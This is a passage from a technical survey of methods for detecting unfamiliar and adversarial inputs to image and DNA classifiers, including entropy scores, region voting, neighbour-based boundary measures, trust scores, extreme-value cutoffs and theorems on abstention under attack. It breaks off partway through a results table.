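The formula also shows why two-dimensional plots exaggerate the problem. In two dimensions, the obvious way to make an outlier is to scale up a training example, which lengthens z and raises confidence. Pearce and colleagues point out that this kind of outlier is not typical of images, and that a network with only two inputs has few patterns to filter.

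To test the filtering more broadly, they shrank the MNIST digits to 9 by 9 black or white pixels, trained a network on them, and classified more than 100 million random images of that size. For each digit, the images classified most confidently were noisy but had features resembling that digit. This supports the filtering explanation, but the resemblance is judged by eye, and the sample covers less than one part in 10¹⁶ of the possible images. Random sampling also doesn't actively search for meaningless images that the network classifies with confidence. Hein and colleagues ran such a search near noise images and found some.

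Pearce and colleagues measured how often entropy fails and why. They trained networks on each of five standard image datasets, using the other four as unfamiliar data. Entropy had an average AUROC of 88.4%, while a density score, which measures how common an image's final features are among the training images, reached 92.6%. They attribute this 4.2-point gain to unfamiliar images that landed in confident regions and to ordinary ambiguous images that made low confidence less informative. The remaining 7.4 points to a perfect score were lost to feature overlap, where familiar and unfamiliar images have nearly the same final features. In the caption to these results, they name numerical rounding of very high confidences as the main cause of failure, but its measured contribution is zero.

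Pearce and colleagues first trained some networks on ImageNet, then trained them further on smaller datasets, such as satellite images and photographs of pets. These networks did much better, with an average AUROC of 99.5% for entropy and almost 100% for density. The test was easy because the datasets look very different from one another. Pearce and colleagues caution that all their unfamiliar images came from unrelated datasets, and that their results do not cover adversarial examples.

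This is a good argument for using entropy to detect accidental novelty, but it applies as much to the entropy of a single prediction as to an average over a region. A regional average might help with feature overlap, because two images with the same final features can have neighbours whose final features differ. Pearce and colleagues did not test this.

### Taking a vote over the region

The same random samples can be used to choose a label rather than to measure uncertainty. In *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, Cao and Gong (2017) made nine altered copies of an MNIST image of a 0, each of which a network classified as a different wrong digit. They used an attack by Carlini and Wagner that searches for the smallest change that succeeds. They then sampled 10,000 random points from a small cube around each altered image, and the network classified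 most of them as 0.

Random samples rarely cross a boundary at a moderate distance, but these images were barely across one. Closeness to the boundary alone doesn't explain the result, however. If the boundary were flat and the cube symmetric, fewer than half of the samples would fall on the original side, because the cube's centre is already on the wrong side. A majority for 0 suggests that the boundary curves around the altered image and that the region of the wrong class is narrow there.

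Cao and Gong's method, region-based classification, replaces the network's answer with the majority label in the cube. A larger cube resists larger alterations, but it can also replace correct answers with wrong ones. Cao and Gong therefore choose the largest cube for which accuracy on ordinary validation images is no lower than the network's. Choosing the size this way requires no adversarial examples, which a defender might not have.

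The method was as accurate as the original network on ordinary test images. Carlini and Wagner's attacks aimed at a particular wrong class succeeded less than 20% of the time on MNIST and less than 7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 100% against the ordinary networks. Pushing the altered images farther past the boundary raised the success rate on MNIST to as much as 64%, with changes twice as large as the original ones. That attack extends existing adversarial examples and does not search directly for an image that the vote would misclassify, so a better attack might succeed more often.

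The vote handles the narrow pocket that both entropies miss, because it depends on which label the neighbours receive. It always gives an answer, but a system could abstain whenever the majority disagrees with the network's label for the original input. An adversarial example deep inside a wrong class would still pass this check. At zoNNscan's radius of 0.025, an image only 0.05 past a flat boundary has about 3 samples in 10,000 on the correct side.

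### Checking every neighbour

Sampling is unnecessary if an input has few enough neighbours to check them all. *Structure of Classifier Boundaries* (Karr, Bowen and colleagues, 2026) studies short DNA sequences, called reads, that are 101 letters long. A Bayes classifier decides whether each read comes from the original SARS virus, the COVID-19 virus or an adenovirus. It calculates the probability of each virus from how often three-letter combinations occur in its genome. Two reads are neighbours if they differ in one position. Each position holds one of the four DNA letters or a symbol for an unreadable letter, so a read has 101 × 4 = 404 neighbours.

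A read is on the boundary if at least one neighbour receives a different label. Karr and colleagues call the number of other labels among the neighbours the Boundary Status. They also define Neighbor Similarity, which depends on how many neighbours share the read's own label. If that share is s, the definition simplifies to

Neighbor Similarity = 1 − √(1 − √s)

It is 1 if all the neighbours agree and 0 if none do. It falls quickly at first, since just one neighbour out of 404 disagreeing reduces it to 0.965. If half disagree, it is 0.46.

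Both measures use labels instead of probabilities, so they can detect disagreement between neighbours even when the classifier is confident about all of them. Among the 5,869 reads, 65% of those the classifier got wrong were on the boundary, compared with 23% of those it got right. Abstaining on every boundary read would have reduced the error rate from 18.4% to 9.4%, at 69.5% coverage.

However, the classifier's own highest probability was as good a guide as Neighbor Similarity. Karr and colleagues found that thresholds on either measure gave almost the same trade-off between accepting correct and incorrect decisions. They recommend Neighbor Similarity mainly for classifiers that give no measure of uncertainty. Estimating Neighbor Similarity may also take less computation than it appears to, because 20 sampled neighbours were enough for a typical error of about 5%.

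They also applied the classifier to reads from other sources, for which none of its three labels could be correct.

| Source of reads | On the boundary | Classified as adenovirus |
|---|---|---|
| The three training viruses | 31% | 33% |
| Random letters | 21% | 91% |
| *E. coli* bacteria | 12% | 93% |
| *P. gingivalis* bacteria | 24% | 86% |
| Human chromosome 1 | 45% | 46% |
| Three other viruses | 52% | 47% |

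A classifier that abstained on the boundary would label about 70% of reads from the training viruses but 88% of those from *E. coli*, for which every label would be wrong. Karr and colleagues explain that the classifier gives almost everything the same label far from its training data, which leaves few boundaries to find. They therefore warn against treating high Neighbor Similarity as confidence there. The human and viral reads do not fit this pattern, and Karr and colleagues have no explanation for the human ones.

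Karr and Ruane (2026), in *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance*, found something similar with four types of classifier, including a very small neural network. They randomly changed letters in the training reads and left the test reads alone. When they changed about 75% of the letters, all four classifiers broke down, and beyond that point they labelled nearly every read as adenovirus. The breakdown probably came at 75% because each position is then equally likely to hold any of the four letters, so nothing of the original sequence survives. For three of the classifiers, the share of test reads on the boundary rose sharply at the breakdown and then began to fall. Boundary measures would therefore have given a warning at first, but a weaker one as the training data moved farther from the test data.

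In another experiment, Karr and Ruane added reads from bacteria and other viruses to the training data, with labels of their own. The boundary almost disappeared in the three classifiers tested, although many of the answers were wrong. With a fifth of the extra reads added, one classifier labelled 5,742 of the 6,000 test reads as *P. gingivalis*, although none of them came from that bacterium. Karr and Ruane describe the result as a "false sense of security" for anyone who uses Neighbor Similarity as a measure of confidence.

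These experiments give direct evidence that boundary measures can fail far from the training data, but they used DNA reads and a neural network much smaller than an image classifier. Nobody could check every possible small change to a photograph in the same way.

### Comparing networks instead of neighbours

Another approach keeps the input fixed and changes the network, since repeated training runs produce different boundaries. In *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary*, Lei, He and colleagues (2022) measured the probability that two networks from separate runs label the same image differently. They trained three types of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ten times in each setting, and compared the networks' labels on 100,000 artificial images that resembled the training data. Settings with less disagreement had higher test accuracy.

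Part of this relationship is unavoidable, because two networks that disagree cannot both be right. Lei and colleagues prove that the average error rate is at least 1 − √(1 − V), where V is the probability of disagreement. With V = 0.19, for example, the error rate is at least 10%. Low disagreement does not guarantee low error, since networks can agree on a wrong answer.

The measure is closely related to entropy. If qᵢ is the share of runs that give an image label i, then two runs chosen at random agree with probability q₁² + q₂² + … + q_C². The negative logarithm of this sum is called collision entropy. Lei and colleagues suggest using ordinary Shannon entropy in future work. For an image that nine runs call a cat and one calls a dog, the Shannon entropy of the labels is 0.14 on the normalised scale for ten classes. If every network were completely certain of its own answer, this value would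 still be 0.14, but the average entropy of the networks' outputs would be zero.

Ten networks need only ten predictions per image, compared with 10,000 for zoNNscan, but all ten have to be trained. Lei and colleagues tested images like the training data, and agreement may be misleading on images unlike it. In Karr and Ruane's experiments, agreement between the four classifiers fell sharply around the breakdown and then rose again, because all four made the same mistake.

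### How boundaries surround an image

How much random sampling misses depends on the shape of the boundaries. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured that shape around 100 CIFAR-10 test images that the networks classified correctly, ten from each class. For each image, they searched for the smallest change that reached a boundary, then for the smallest such change at right angles to the first, and continued until they had 50 directions, all at right angles to one another. They also measured distances to the boundary in 100 random directions within the subspace that these directions spanned, for subspaces of up to 50 dimensions.

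The distance to the boundary increased slowly and smoothly as Paiton and colleagues added dimensions, usually with no large gaps between the chosen directions. In the ordinary networks, a person would hardly notice even the 50th change. If the boundary were a single flat surface and the search had found its nearest point exactly, moving at right angles to the path to that point could not reach the boundary. The result therefore suggests that boundaries curve around images or that several are nearby. Paiton and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are not isolated points or the result of a few sharp spikes in the boundary.

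The recorded distances may understate how far away the boundaries are. Paiton and colleagues excluded boundary points outside the valid pixel range, and in the ordinary networks as few as 40% of the random directions had a boundary point within that range.

Random sampling is more likely to find a boundary of this kind than a single flat one, but the improvement is limited. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a random sample with a radius of 0.025 moves about 0.80 in total, but only about 0.10 within any particular 50-dimensional subspace. That is seven times the typical movement in one direction, but a sample would still usually miss a boundary in that subspace at a distance of 0.2. Paiton and colleagues also found that boundaries curved much more within the subspaces chosen by their attack than within random ones, so random directions poorly represent those that matter to an attacker.

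They compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, whose training data also included adversarial examples with their correct labels. Adversarial training made the boundaries flatter and moved them farther from the images. The training method affected both properties much more than architecture or accuracy did. However, Lei and colleagues found that adversarial training increased disagreement between runs and lowered test accuracy, so greater distance from the boundary does not imply greater consistency between runs.

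Paiton and colleagues also recorded which wrong class lay across the boundary in each of the 50 directions, then calculated the entropy of these classes. Unlike zoNNscan, this measure does not depend on the network's confidence. Adversarial training raised this entropy for eight of the ten original classes, including deer (from 1.41 to 1.98) and cats (from 1.56 to 1.97). It fell for birds (from 1.72 to 1.59) and ships (from 1.74 to 1.39). Each figure comes from only ten images, so the exceptions may not be reliable.

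So the networks with more distant boundaries, which are harder to attack with small changes, usually had a wider variety of classes around each image. High entropy among nearby classes shows that many wrong answers are possible, but it doesn't measure how small a change would produce one.

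## Whether distance from the training data is a better guide than the boundary

Boundary scores use only the classifier's outputs, so an input far from the training data can look safe because it is also far from the boundary. A distance score uses the training examples as well.

Suppose the training examples of class A fill a disc of radius 1 centred on (−5, 0), and those of class B fill a disc of the same size centred on (5, 0). The decision boundary is the vertical axis, and the logit gap in favour of B equals the horizontal coordinate. An input at (15, 0) is 9 units from the nearest training example. It is also 15 units from the boundary, three times as far as the centre of class B is.

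The classifier assigns this distant input to class B with 99.99997% probability. Boundary entropy in a small region around the input is below 0.00001, compared with about 0.06 at the centre of class B. An entropy threshold that accepts typical members of class B will therefore also accept this input, whereas a rule to abstain on inputs more than 1 unit from the training data would reject it.

Distance alone fails in the opposite case, where an input is close to the training data but its class is uncertain. If the two discs overlapped, an input in the overlap would be close to many training examples, so a distance rule would accept it. Entropy would be high there because the boundary would run through the overlap.

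### The trust score

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, propose a score that compares two distances:

trust score = distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one / distance to the predicted class

A score below 1 is a warning, because some other class is closer than the predicted one.

The procedure first removes outliers from the training data. For each example, it finds the radius of the smallest ball that contains ten examples of the same class, then discards the fraction α of examples with the largest radii. Without this step, a single stray example can distort the score. For instance, a stray example labeled B at (15, 1) would reduce the far input's distance to class B from 9 to 1.

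With the stray example removed, the far input is 19 units from class A and 9 from class B, so its trust score is 19/9, or 2.1. Typical members of class B score much higher because they have close neighbours in their own class. An input at (1.4, 0), between the two classes, also scores 2.1, and the classifier's confidence there is only 80%. The trust score therefore marks the far input as doubtful, but boundary entropy does not.

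But the score is a ratio, so it also depends on where the other class is. If class A were 90 units farther to the left, the far input's score would rise to 109/9, or 12.1, although it would be no closer to class B. The triangle inequality gives the general limit:

trust score ≤ 1 + D/d

Here d is the input's distance to the predicted class, and D is the largest distance from any example of that class to the other class. The score approaches 1 as d grows, which improves on softmax confidence. With a threshold of 2, the classifier always abstains once d exceeds D. D is 10 in the original example but 100 after class A moves. "Far" is therefore relative to the gap between the classes, and an input can still score well when its distance from the predicted class is many times that class's width.

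Jiang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, the trust score shows whether a classifier agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always chooses the most probable class. They assume that each class lies near its own manifold, and that an input is more likely to belong to one class than another if its distance to the first is less than 1 − γ times its distance to the second. With γ = 0.2 and enough data, a trust score above 1.25 means that the two classifiers agree, and a score below 0.8 means that they disagree. The amount of data needed depends on the dimension of the manifold, not on the number of pixels.

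As Jiang and colleagues point out, agreement with the Bayes-optimal classifier does not guarantee a correct answer, because even that classifier makes errors. The theorem is especially weak support for the far input because it assumes that the closer class is more likely there, which is what an engineer would want to check. Even if B is the more likely of the two labels, both could be wrong.

On five small datasets with relatively few features, the trust score identified correct and incorrect answers better than the classifier's own confidence, whether the classifier was a neural network, a random forest or logistic regression. On MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 it brought little or no improvement, even when the researchers measured distances between a network's late-layer features, and they describe CIFAR-100 as "essentially a negative result". These tests concerned errors on ordinary test images,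 most of which are close to the training data.

### Turning distance into a confidence

Noise is a better test of the trust score's main advantage. In *MACEst*, Green, Rowe and Polleri (2021) trained a random forest on MNIST images compressed to 50 numbers each. They calibrated its confidence with four standard methods, which adjust it to match accuracy on held-out data. On 10,000 images of uniform noise, about 30% of the calibrated confidences were still above 80%, but 95% of the trust scores were 1.05 or lower. The noise was about equally far from every digit, so the ratio's weakness did not matter.

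A trust score is not a probability, however, and it takes no account of how often the classifier errs near an input. MACEst, short for Model Agnostic Confidence Estimator, tries to supply both. For each class, it finds the input's nearest neighbours in a separate labelled dataset and calculates

uncertainty = α × local error + β × distance

The local error counts the classifier's mistakes among the neighbours, giving more weight to closer neighbours. The printed formula appears to count correct answers, contrary to the explanation beside it. The distance term adds up the neighbours' distances, dividing the closest by 1, the next by 2 and so on. The method fits α and β during training to make the final confidence match accuracy. It computes that confidence by dividing each class's uncertainty by the average over all classes, then applying a softmax that gives less uncertain classes higher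 confidence.

That division makes the result relative again. The far input has no misclassified neighbours, so its uncertainties are proportional to distance, and the ratio between the two classes is about 19 to 9, the same as the trust score. Moving class A away would raise the confidence in B. Confidence falls to an even split only when the input's distance is large compared with the gap between the classes. The two measures also gave similar rankings in the experiments, with a rank correlation of 0.96 on ordinary digits and 0.84 on noise.

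MACEst often gave noise a confidence of about 10%, the lowest sensible value for ten classes. Green and colleagues also added increasing amounts of random noise to ordinary test data. The forest's accuracy eventually fell to about 10%, and MACEst's average confidence fell with it, while the confidences from the calibration methods levelled off at about 50%. On unaltered data, MACEst did better than the calibration methods on MNIST and a set of brain recordings, but was similar or worse on most of the other five datasets. It did relatively badly on text, where the researchers used only a simple measure of similarity. They also expect MACEst to resist adversarial attacks, but did not test it against any.

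A single number also does not show why a prediction is doubtful. *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions* (Shahbazi and Asudeh, 2022) bases its warnings on two measures of the training examples around an input, namely how poorly they represent it and how much their labels vary. In the paper's example, a judge who receives a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend could cite a lack of similar cases as a reason to disregard it. The far input's neighbours all belong to class B, so their labels do not vary, but they are unusually far away, which a ratio between classes does not show.

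### Training a network to predict distance

Chetan and Kwatra (2022), in *Distance Learner*, use absolute distance. Their network estimates how far an input is from each class's manifold instead of giving class probabilities. Since real training examples lie on or near the manifold, the researchers have to create examples at known distances from it:

1. Find a training example's nearest neighbours and use them to estimate the directions in which the manifold runs.
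2. Move the example slightly along the manifold, then a chosen distance at right angles to it.
3. Train the network to output the chosen distance for the example's own class and a fixed high value for every other class.

The classifier picks the class with the smallest predicted distance, and abstains if that distance is above a tolerance threshold. In the two-dimensional example, if the predicted distance was accurate, the classifier would abstain on the far input at any tolerance below 9, wherever class A was.

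That accuracy is the weak point, because the artificial examples fill only thin bands around the manifolds and the network must extrapolate everywhere else. In one test, the data formed two intertwined spirals in a 500-dimensional space. Plots of a flat slice through this space show the network abstaining far from both spirals, where an ordinary classifier was almost 100% confident.

The design does not guarantee this behaviour in every direction. The network uses ReLUs followed by a sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The reasoning behind the theorem of Hein and colleagues implies that the sigmoid's input will usually tend to positive or negative infinity far from the data. If it tends to negative infinity, the predicted distance approaches 0 and the classifier gives an answer.

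The main security test used two concentric spheres, one for each class, with 50 dimensions in a 500-dimensional space. Within the bands, the typical error in predicted distance was about 0.004, compared with a tolerance of 0.14. Chetan and Kwatra then attacked the network with 100 small steps, each chosen to make the correct class look farther away and the other class closer. The network was much more robust than an ordinary classifier and about as robust as adversarially trained ones, although it was trained without adversarial examples.

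All of this evidence comes from artificial shapes. The method also requires knowing the manifold's dimension, which is uncertain for photographs. Even for the spirals in the attack experiments, Chetan and Kwatra had to use the exact directions perpendicular to the manifold, because their estimates from neighbouring points were too inaccurate.

### Deciding when a distance is extreme

A distance rule needs a cutoff, and one cutoff may not suit every class, since some classes vary more than others. Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples*, derive a cutoff for each class from extreme value theory. This branch of statistics studies unusually large values, such as the heights of rogue waves. Under mild conditions, the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold follow approximately the same family of distributions, whatever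 the original distribution was. Their method, called SPADE, has four steps:

1. Run the trained network on its training examples, take each example's features from a late layer and rescale them to length 1.
2. Measure the distance from each example's features to those of its k-th nearest neighbour in the same class.
3. For each class, keep only the distances above a threshold and fit a generalised Pareto distribution to them.
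4. For a new input, measure the same distance to its predicted class, and abstain if it exceeds the distribution's 1 − τ quantile.

The fitted distribution gives the probability that one of these large distances is no greater than z:

F(z) = 1 − [1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)

Here μ sets where the tail begins, σ sets its scale, and ξ determines how quickly it thins out. As ξ approaches 0, the tail becomes exponential. Suppose distances above 0.2 in class B have an exponential tail with a scale of 0.05. With τ = 0.05, the cutoff is 0.2 + 0.05 × log 20, or about 0.35. If a tenth of the class's examples have distances above 0.2, this cutoff rejects 5% of that tenth, or 0.5% of the class.

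The method would accept the far input because its first step rescales both (15, 0) and (5, 0) to (1, 0), making the far input identical to the centre of class B. Without the rescaling, the far input's distance would be 9, and the method would clearly reject it regardless of class A's position. The same problem can occur in a real network, even though direction may carry most of the useful information in its features. In a ReLU network without biases, for example, the rescaling cancels the effect of multiplying an input by ten.

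The guarantee against out-of-distribution inputs holds largely by definition, because Atienza and colleagues define such an input as one extremely far from the training classes in the network's feature space. The guarantee therefore does not cover an unfamiliar photograph whose features are close to those of a training class.

Their theorem on adversarial examples says more. It assumes that the features are K-Lipschitz, meaning that changing an input by a distance ε moves its features by at most Kε. Suppose an attacker alters a training image so that the network gives it a wrong class. Then, with probability at least 1 − τ, either the classifier abstains or

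ε ≥ (S − q)/K

Here S is a distance that separates features of the two classes with probability 1 − τ, and q is the abstention cutoff. To avoid abstention, the altered image must come within q of the wrong class. Since the original image was at least S away, its features must have moved by at least S − q, by the triangle inequality. With S = 0.8, q = 0.3 and K = 50, the attacker must change the image by at least (0.8 − 0.3)/50 = 0.01.

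The theorem rules out only changes below the bound, and it is useful only if the classes are well separated and K is small. Atienza and colleagues report that the bound was positive in their experiments. The printed formula uses the cutoff q for the original class, but it should use the one for the wrong class, since the classifier tests the input against its predicted class. The probability refers to typical pairs of examples, while an attacker could start from an image unusually close to another class. The derivation also assumes that the attacker starts from a training image, but most attackers would alter a new one.

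### Results for the extreme-value method

For ImageNet, the researchers compared SPADE with four existing scores on a residual network. The table shows AUROC for SPADE and the three most relevant existing scores. The first two datasets contain images that closely resemble ImageNet's. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features are from a class average, adjusted for how much the features vary in each direction.

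| Unfamiliar images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest-neighbour distance | SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 73% | 52% | 63% | 62% |
| NINCO | 81% | 68% | 79% | 78% |
| iNaturalist | 88% | 76% | 85% | 85% |
| Textures | 83% | 94% | 96% | 96% |
| OpenImages-O | 85% | 78% | 86% | 86% |

Plain nearest-neighbour distance did slightly better than SPADE on four of the five datasets, so fitting a distribution did not improve detection. But SPADE needs less data. When the researchers discarded most of the CIFAR-100 training examples, SPADE's performance remained stable while nearest-neighbour distance became much less accurate.

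Softmax confidence did better than both distance scores on the two sets of images that resemble the training data. On the other three sets, the distance scores had a higher average, but only because of the texture photographs. Without those, confidence averaged 86.5% and the two distance scores 85.5%. On SSB-hard, catching 95% of the unfamiliar images with SPADE would mean rejecting 85% of the familiar ones.

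To create adversarial examples, Atienza and colleagues altered training images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with the fast gradient sign method, using changes between 0.001 and 0.004. On CIFAR-10, the average AUROC was 86.1% for SPADE, 85.8% for nearest-neighbour distance and 82.0% for confidence. On CIFAR-100, the averages were 84.5%, 83.7% and 83.5%. On both datasets, catching 95% of the altered images would have meant rejecting more than half of the ordinary ones. The attack takes a single step and is not designed to stay close to the training data, so these results do not show how SPADE would perform against an attacker who knew about it.

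### A broader comparison of scores

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared about twenty scores, many in several versions. They trained a convolutional network, VGG-13, from scratch and fine-tuned a vision transformer pretrained on images. The familiar data came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with broader classes, and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. They used a separate image model to measure how similar eight other datasets were to each of these, and sorted them into near, middle and far groups.

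They ranked the scores by risk and coverage across all thresholds. When testing for unfamiliar images, they removed familiar images that the network had misclassified, so that flagging ordinary errors would not improve a score's rank. They used a Friedman test to check whether the average ranks differed by more than chance would explain. They then used pairwise tests at the 5% level, corrected for the number of comparisons, to identify groups of scores that were statistically tied for best.

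| What the score had to detect | Leading scores on VGG-13 | Leading scores on the vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on familiar images | Softmax confidence, generalised entropy | Softmax confidence, several kinds of entropy |
| Near unfamiliar images | Largest logit, energy, NNGuide | GradNorm, kernel PCA error |
| Middle and far unfamiliar images | NNGuide, fDBD, CTM | GradNorm, kernel PCA error |

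The first row supports using the classifier's own probabilities to detect ordinary mistakes. Energy, in the second row, is a smoothed version of the largest logit. The third row supports using what Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier call geometry-aware scores on the convolutional network, but only NNGuide compares the input with individual training examples. It multiplies a logit-based score by the input's similarity to its nearest neighbours, giving more weight to neighbours that the network classified confidently. CTM measures the angle between the input's features and the nearest class's weight vector.

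The fDBD score is also based on the boundary. It averages the distances from the input's features to the boundaries with the other classes, then divides by the features' distance from the mean of the training data. In the two-dimensional example, that mean is at the origin. The far input scores 15/15 and the centre of class B scores 5/5, which both equal 1, so fDBD does not distinguish them. Its success on images therefore does not show that it detects every input far from the data.

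On the transformer, GradNorm measures how much the last layer's weights would change if one more training step pushed the output towards equal probabilities. Kernel PCA error is closer to a distance from the manifold. The method fits a curved, lower-dimensional surface to the training features and measures how poorly that surface reproduces the input's features.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute the different order to how tightly each network groups its features. In VGG-13 trained on TinyImageNet, the features of each class cluster around an average that nearly lines up with the class's weight vector, so similarity to a class is informative. The transformer's classes are less compact and less closely aligned with its weights, probably because it kept some structure from its earlier training. But the networks differ in both architecture and training history, so the comparison can't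 show which difference changed the order.

The rankings also don't show how large the differences are. The main results give numbers only for the best score in each setting, measured by AUGRC, which is the share of inputs that the classifier accepts and gets wrong, averaged over all thresholds. Lower is better. On CIFAR-10, averaging 50 predictions with random units switched off raised the best AUGRC for ordinary errors from 3.9 to 4.5 and worsened the results for seven of the eight unfamiliar datasets. On TinyImageNet, it lowered the value for ordinary errors from 97.1 to 91.4 and improved every other result. Extra predictions can therefore help when there are many classes, but these came from altered networks, not from random points around the input as in zoNNscan.

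The ranking of methods may change again for other kinds of images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite a 2025 benchmark of 24 methods on 14 medical datasets, in which scores based on features usually did better than those based on output probabilities. Methods that worked well on everyday photographs often failed on the medical datasets.

### When an unfamiliar input has familiar features

Distance scores usually compare features because differences in pixel values are a poor guide to similarity. Moving a digit a few pixels sideways can change many pixel values without changing which digit it is. Features leave out some of these irrelevant changes, but they may also leave out the details that make an input unfamiliar.

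Suppose the classifier in the two-dimensional example has a single feature, the horizontal coordinate, which is enough to separate A from B. An input at (5, 40) is 39 units from the nearest training example, but its feature is 5, the same as at the centre of class B, so its feature distance is zero. The trust score, MACEst and SPADE would all accept it if they used this feature, as would a boundary score. No cutoff or fitted distribution could distinguish it from an input at the centre of class B, because the feature omits the vertical coordinate.

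Li and colleagues argue that out-of-distribution detectors measure the wrong thing, and their criticism applies here. The same kind of feature overlap limited the density score of Pearce and colleagues.

Changing the network can matter more than changing the score. Atienza and colleagues applied the distance score SPADE to three networks for CIFAR-10 and tested it on photographs of places. AUROC was 72% with VGG-16, 91% with a residual network and 99.7% with a vision transformer. On house numbers, however, the transformer reached 82% and the residual network 92%. A distance score that works on one network or dataset may therefore not work on another. An attacker can also search for inputs whose features match those of the wrong class.

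## What has been proved about abstention and security

Two theorems about abstention under attack seem to disagree because they describe different attackers. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness*, prove that abstaining can cut an attacker's chance of success from nearly one half to almost zero. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that, with unlimited computing time, an option to abstain at most doubles the size of the changes a classifier can withstand.

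### An attacker with unlimited range and a random direction

A small change to an image can move its features a long way. The guarantee for SPADE, the extreme-value method, weakens as this amplification grows. Balcan and colleagues study the case in which the amplification has no limit.

Their attacker starts from an input's features, a point in a space of n₂ dimensions, and can move this point any distance within a randomly drawn subspace of n₃ dimensions. If n₃ is 1, the attacker can move the point only along one random line. The attacker knows the network, the input, its true class and the subspace. The correct class stays the same because the change to the image itself is assumed to be tiny or irrelevant, like a change in brightness.

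No defence could stop an attacker who also chose the direction, since that attacker could move the features of a cat exactly onto those of a dog. With a random direction, the outcome depends on whether the classifier can abstain. Balcan and colleagues prove that a classifier that always answers has at least one class on which the attacker wins almost half the time. The proof compares volumes:

1. Draw a ball around the origin that contains nearly all the data of every class, then a much larger ball with the same centre.
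2. The classifier gives a label to every point in the larger ball. With two or more classes, at least one of them fills no more than half of its volume. Call that class A.
3. Shift the larger ball so that its centre is an example of class A. The shift is tiny compared with the ball, which still covers almost the same points. Nearly half of its volume, or more, therefore has a label other than A.
4. A random point in the shifted ball lies in a random direction from the example. In nearly half of all directions, then, there is some distance at which the classifier gives a wrong answer.

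More precisely, for any small δ, the attacker wins with probability at least 1/2 − δ on all but a fraction δ of class A's examples. This holds for any shape of decision boundary. Bending the boundary around one class to protect it leaves another class more exposed.

The proof uses a larger ball whose radius is √n₂/δ times that of the smaller one. With 128 features and δ = 0.05, this factor is 226, so the attacker may have to move the features far beyond any natural data. The theorem does not cover a network that limits the size of its features, for example by rescaling them to a fixed length.

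One half is also only a minimum, because the proof considers movement in one direction and the attacker can also move the opposite way along the same line. Against a linear classifier, trying both directions almost always succeeds. Such a classifier computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the features, so every score changes at a constant rate along the line. Far enough in one direction, the class whose score rises fastest has the highest score, and far enough in the other, the class whose score rises slowest does. The true class cannot be both unless the rates tie, so the classifier is wrong in at least one direction.

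Balcan and colleagues point out that abstaining close to a linear boundary does not help, because the attacker can move the features past the region where the classifier abstains. Abstaining when boundary entropy is high would fail for the same reason.

### Abstaining when no training example is near

In this defence, the classifier finds the training example whose features are closest to the input's and returns that example's class if the distance is below a threshold τ. Otherwise it abstains. It therefore answers only inside small balls around the training examples, so an attacker must reach a ball around an example of a wrong class.

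The robust error for an input is the probability, over random subspaces, that the attacker can reach a wrong answer. The theorem gives the bound

robust error ≤ m × [cτ / (r√(1 − n₃/n₂))]^(n₂ − n₃)

Here m is the number of training examples, r is the distance from the input's features to the nearest training example of another class, and c is a constant. The threshold τ must be much smaller than r√(1 − n₃/n₂).

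The proof is simplest for a single line. Seen from the input, a ball of radius τ at a distance of at least r blocks roughly (τ/r)^(n₂ − 1) of all directions, a tiny fraction when there are many dimensions. Multiplying this fraction by m accounts for all the training examples. For larger subspaces, the proof adds one random direction at a time.

Suppose there are 50,000 training examples and 128 features, the attacker is restricted to a single line, and the quantity in square brackets is 0.5. The bound is then 50,000 × 0.5¹²⁷, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁴. It is very sensitive to the assumed value of 0.5. At 0.9, the bound is 8%, and above 0.92 it exceeds 1 and gives no information.

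The theorem does not specify c, so an engineer cannot generally calculate the bound from measured distances, but for a single line, elementary geometry shows that c = 1 is enough. The appendix restates the theorem with an extra term, m × c₀^(n₂ − n₃), where c₀ is another unspecified constant between 0 and 1. If c₀ were 0.95, this term alone would equal 74 in the example. The term comes from the argument for larger subspaces and is unnecessary for a single line.

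The guarantee weakens quickly as the attacker's subspace grows. If τ/r = 0.5 and c = 1, and we ignore the additional term, the bound is about 10⁻⁵ for a subspace with 64 of the 128 dimensions. When the subspace has 120 dimensions, the quantity in brackets is 2 and the bound is useless.

It matters even more that the direction is random. The theorem still holds if some directions are more likely than others, but the bound grows in proportion to how strongly the attacker can favour particular directions. The theorem does not cover an attacker who can choose the exact direction. Real attacks on images usually search for pixel changes that push the features towards a wrong class, so their directions are far from random.

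A rule that always abstained would also satisfy the bound, so Balcan and colleagues limit abstention on natural inputs too. Suppose a ball of radius τ/2 contains 0.1% of the natural data. The chance that none of the 50,000 training examples falls inside it is about 2 × 10⁻²². If at least one does, every natural input in the ball is within τ of a training example, so the classifier answers. A moderate number of such balls must cover most of each class. The features therefore need to form tight clusters that are far apart compared with τ.

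A larger training set allows a smaller threshold. In an example with two classes spread along two line segments, the best threshold shrinks roughly in proportion to (log m)/m, where m is the number of training examples.

### The same attack on CIFAR-10 features

Contrastive learning is meant to produce this kind of clustering. It trains a network to pull the features of matching images together and push the features of other images apart. In the supervised version, images match if they have the same class. The self-supervised version uses no labels, and images match if they are altered copies of the same original.

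Balcan and colleagues trained both versions on CIFAR-10 with 512 features and calculated exactly the best attack along random lines. They compared a linear classifier with their rule at τ = 2. In some tests they also deleted training examples within about 2 of an example from another class.

| Training and rule | Wrong on ordinary images | Wrong under attack | Abstains on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
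| Supervised, linear | 5.6% | 100% | 0% |
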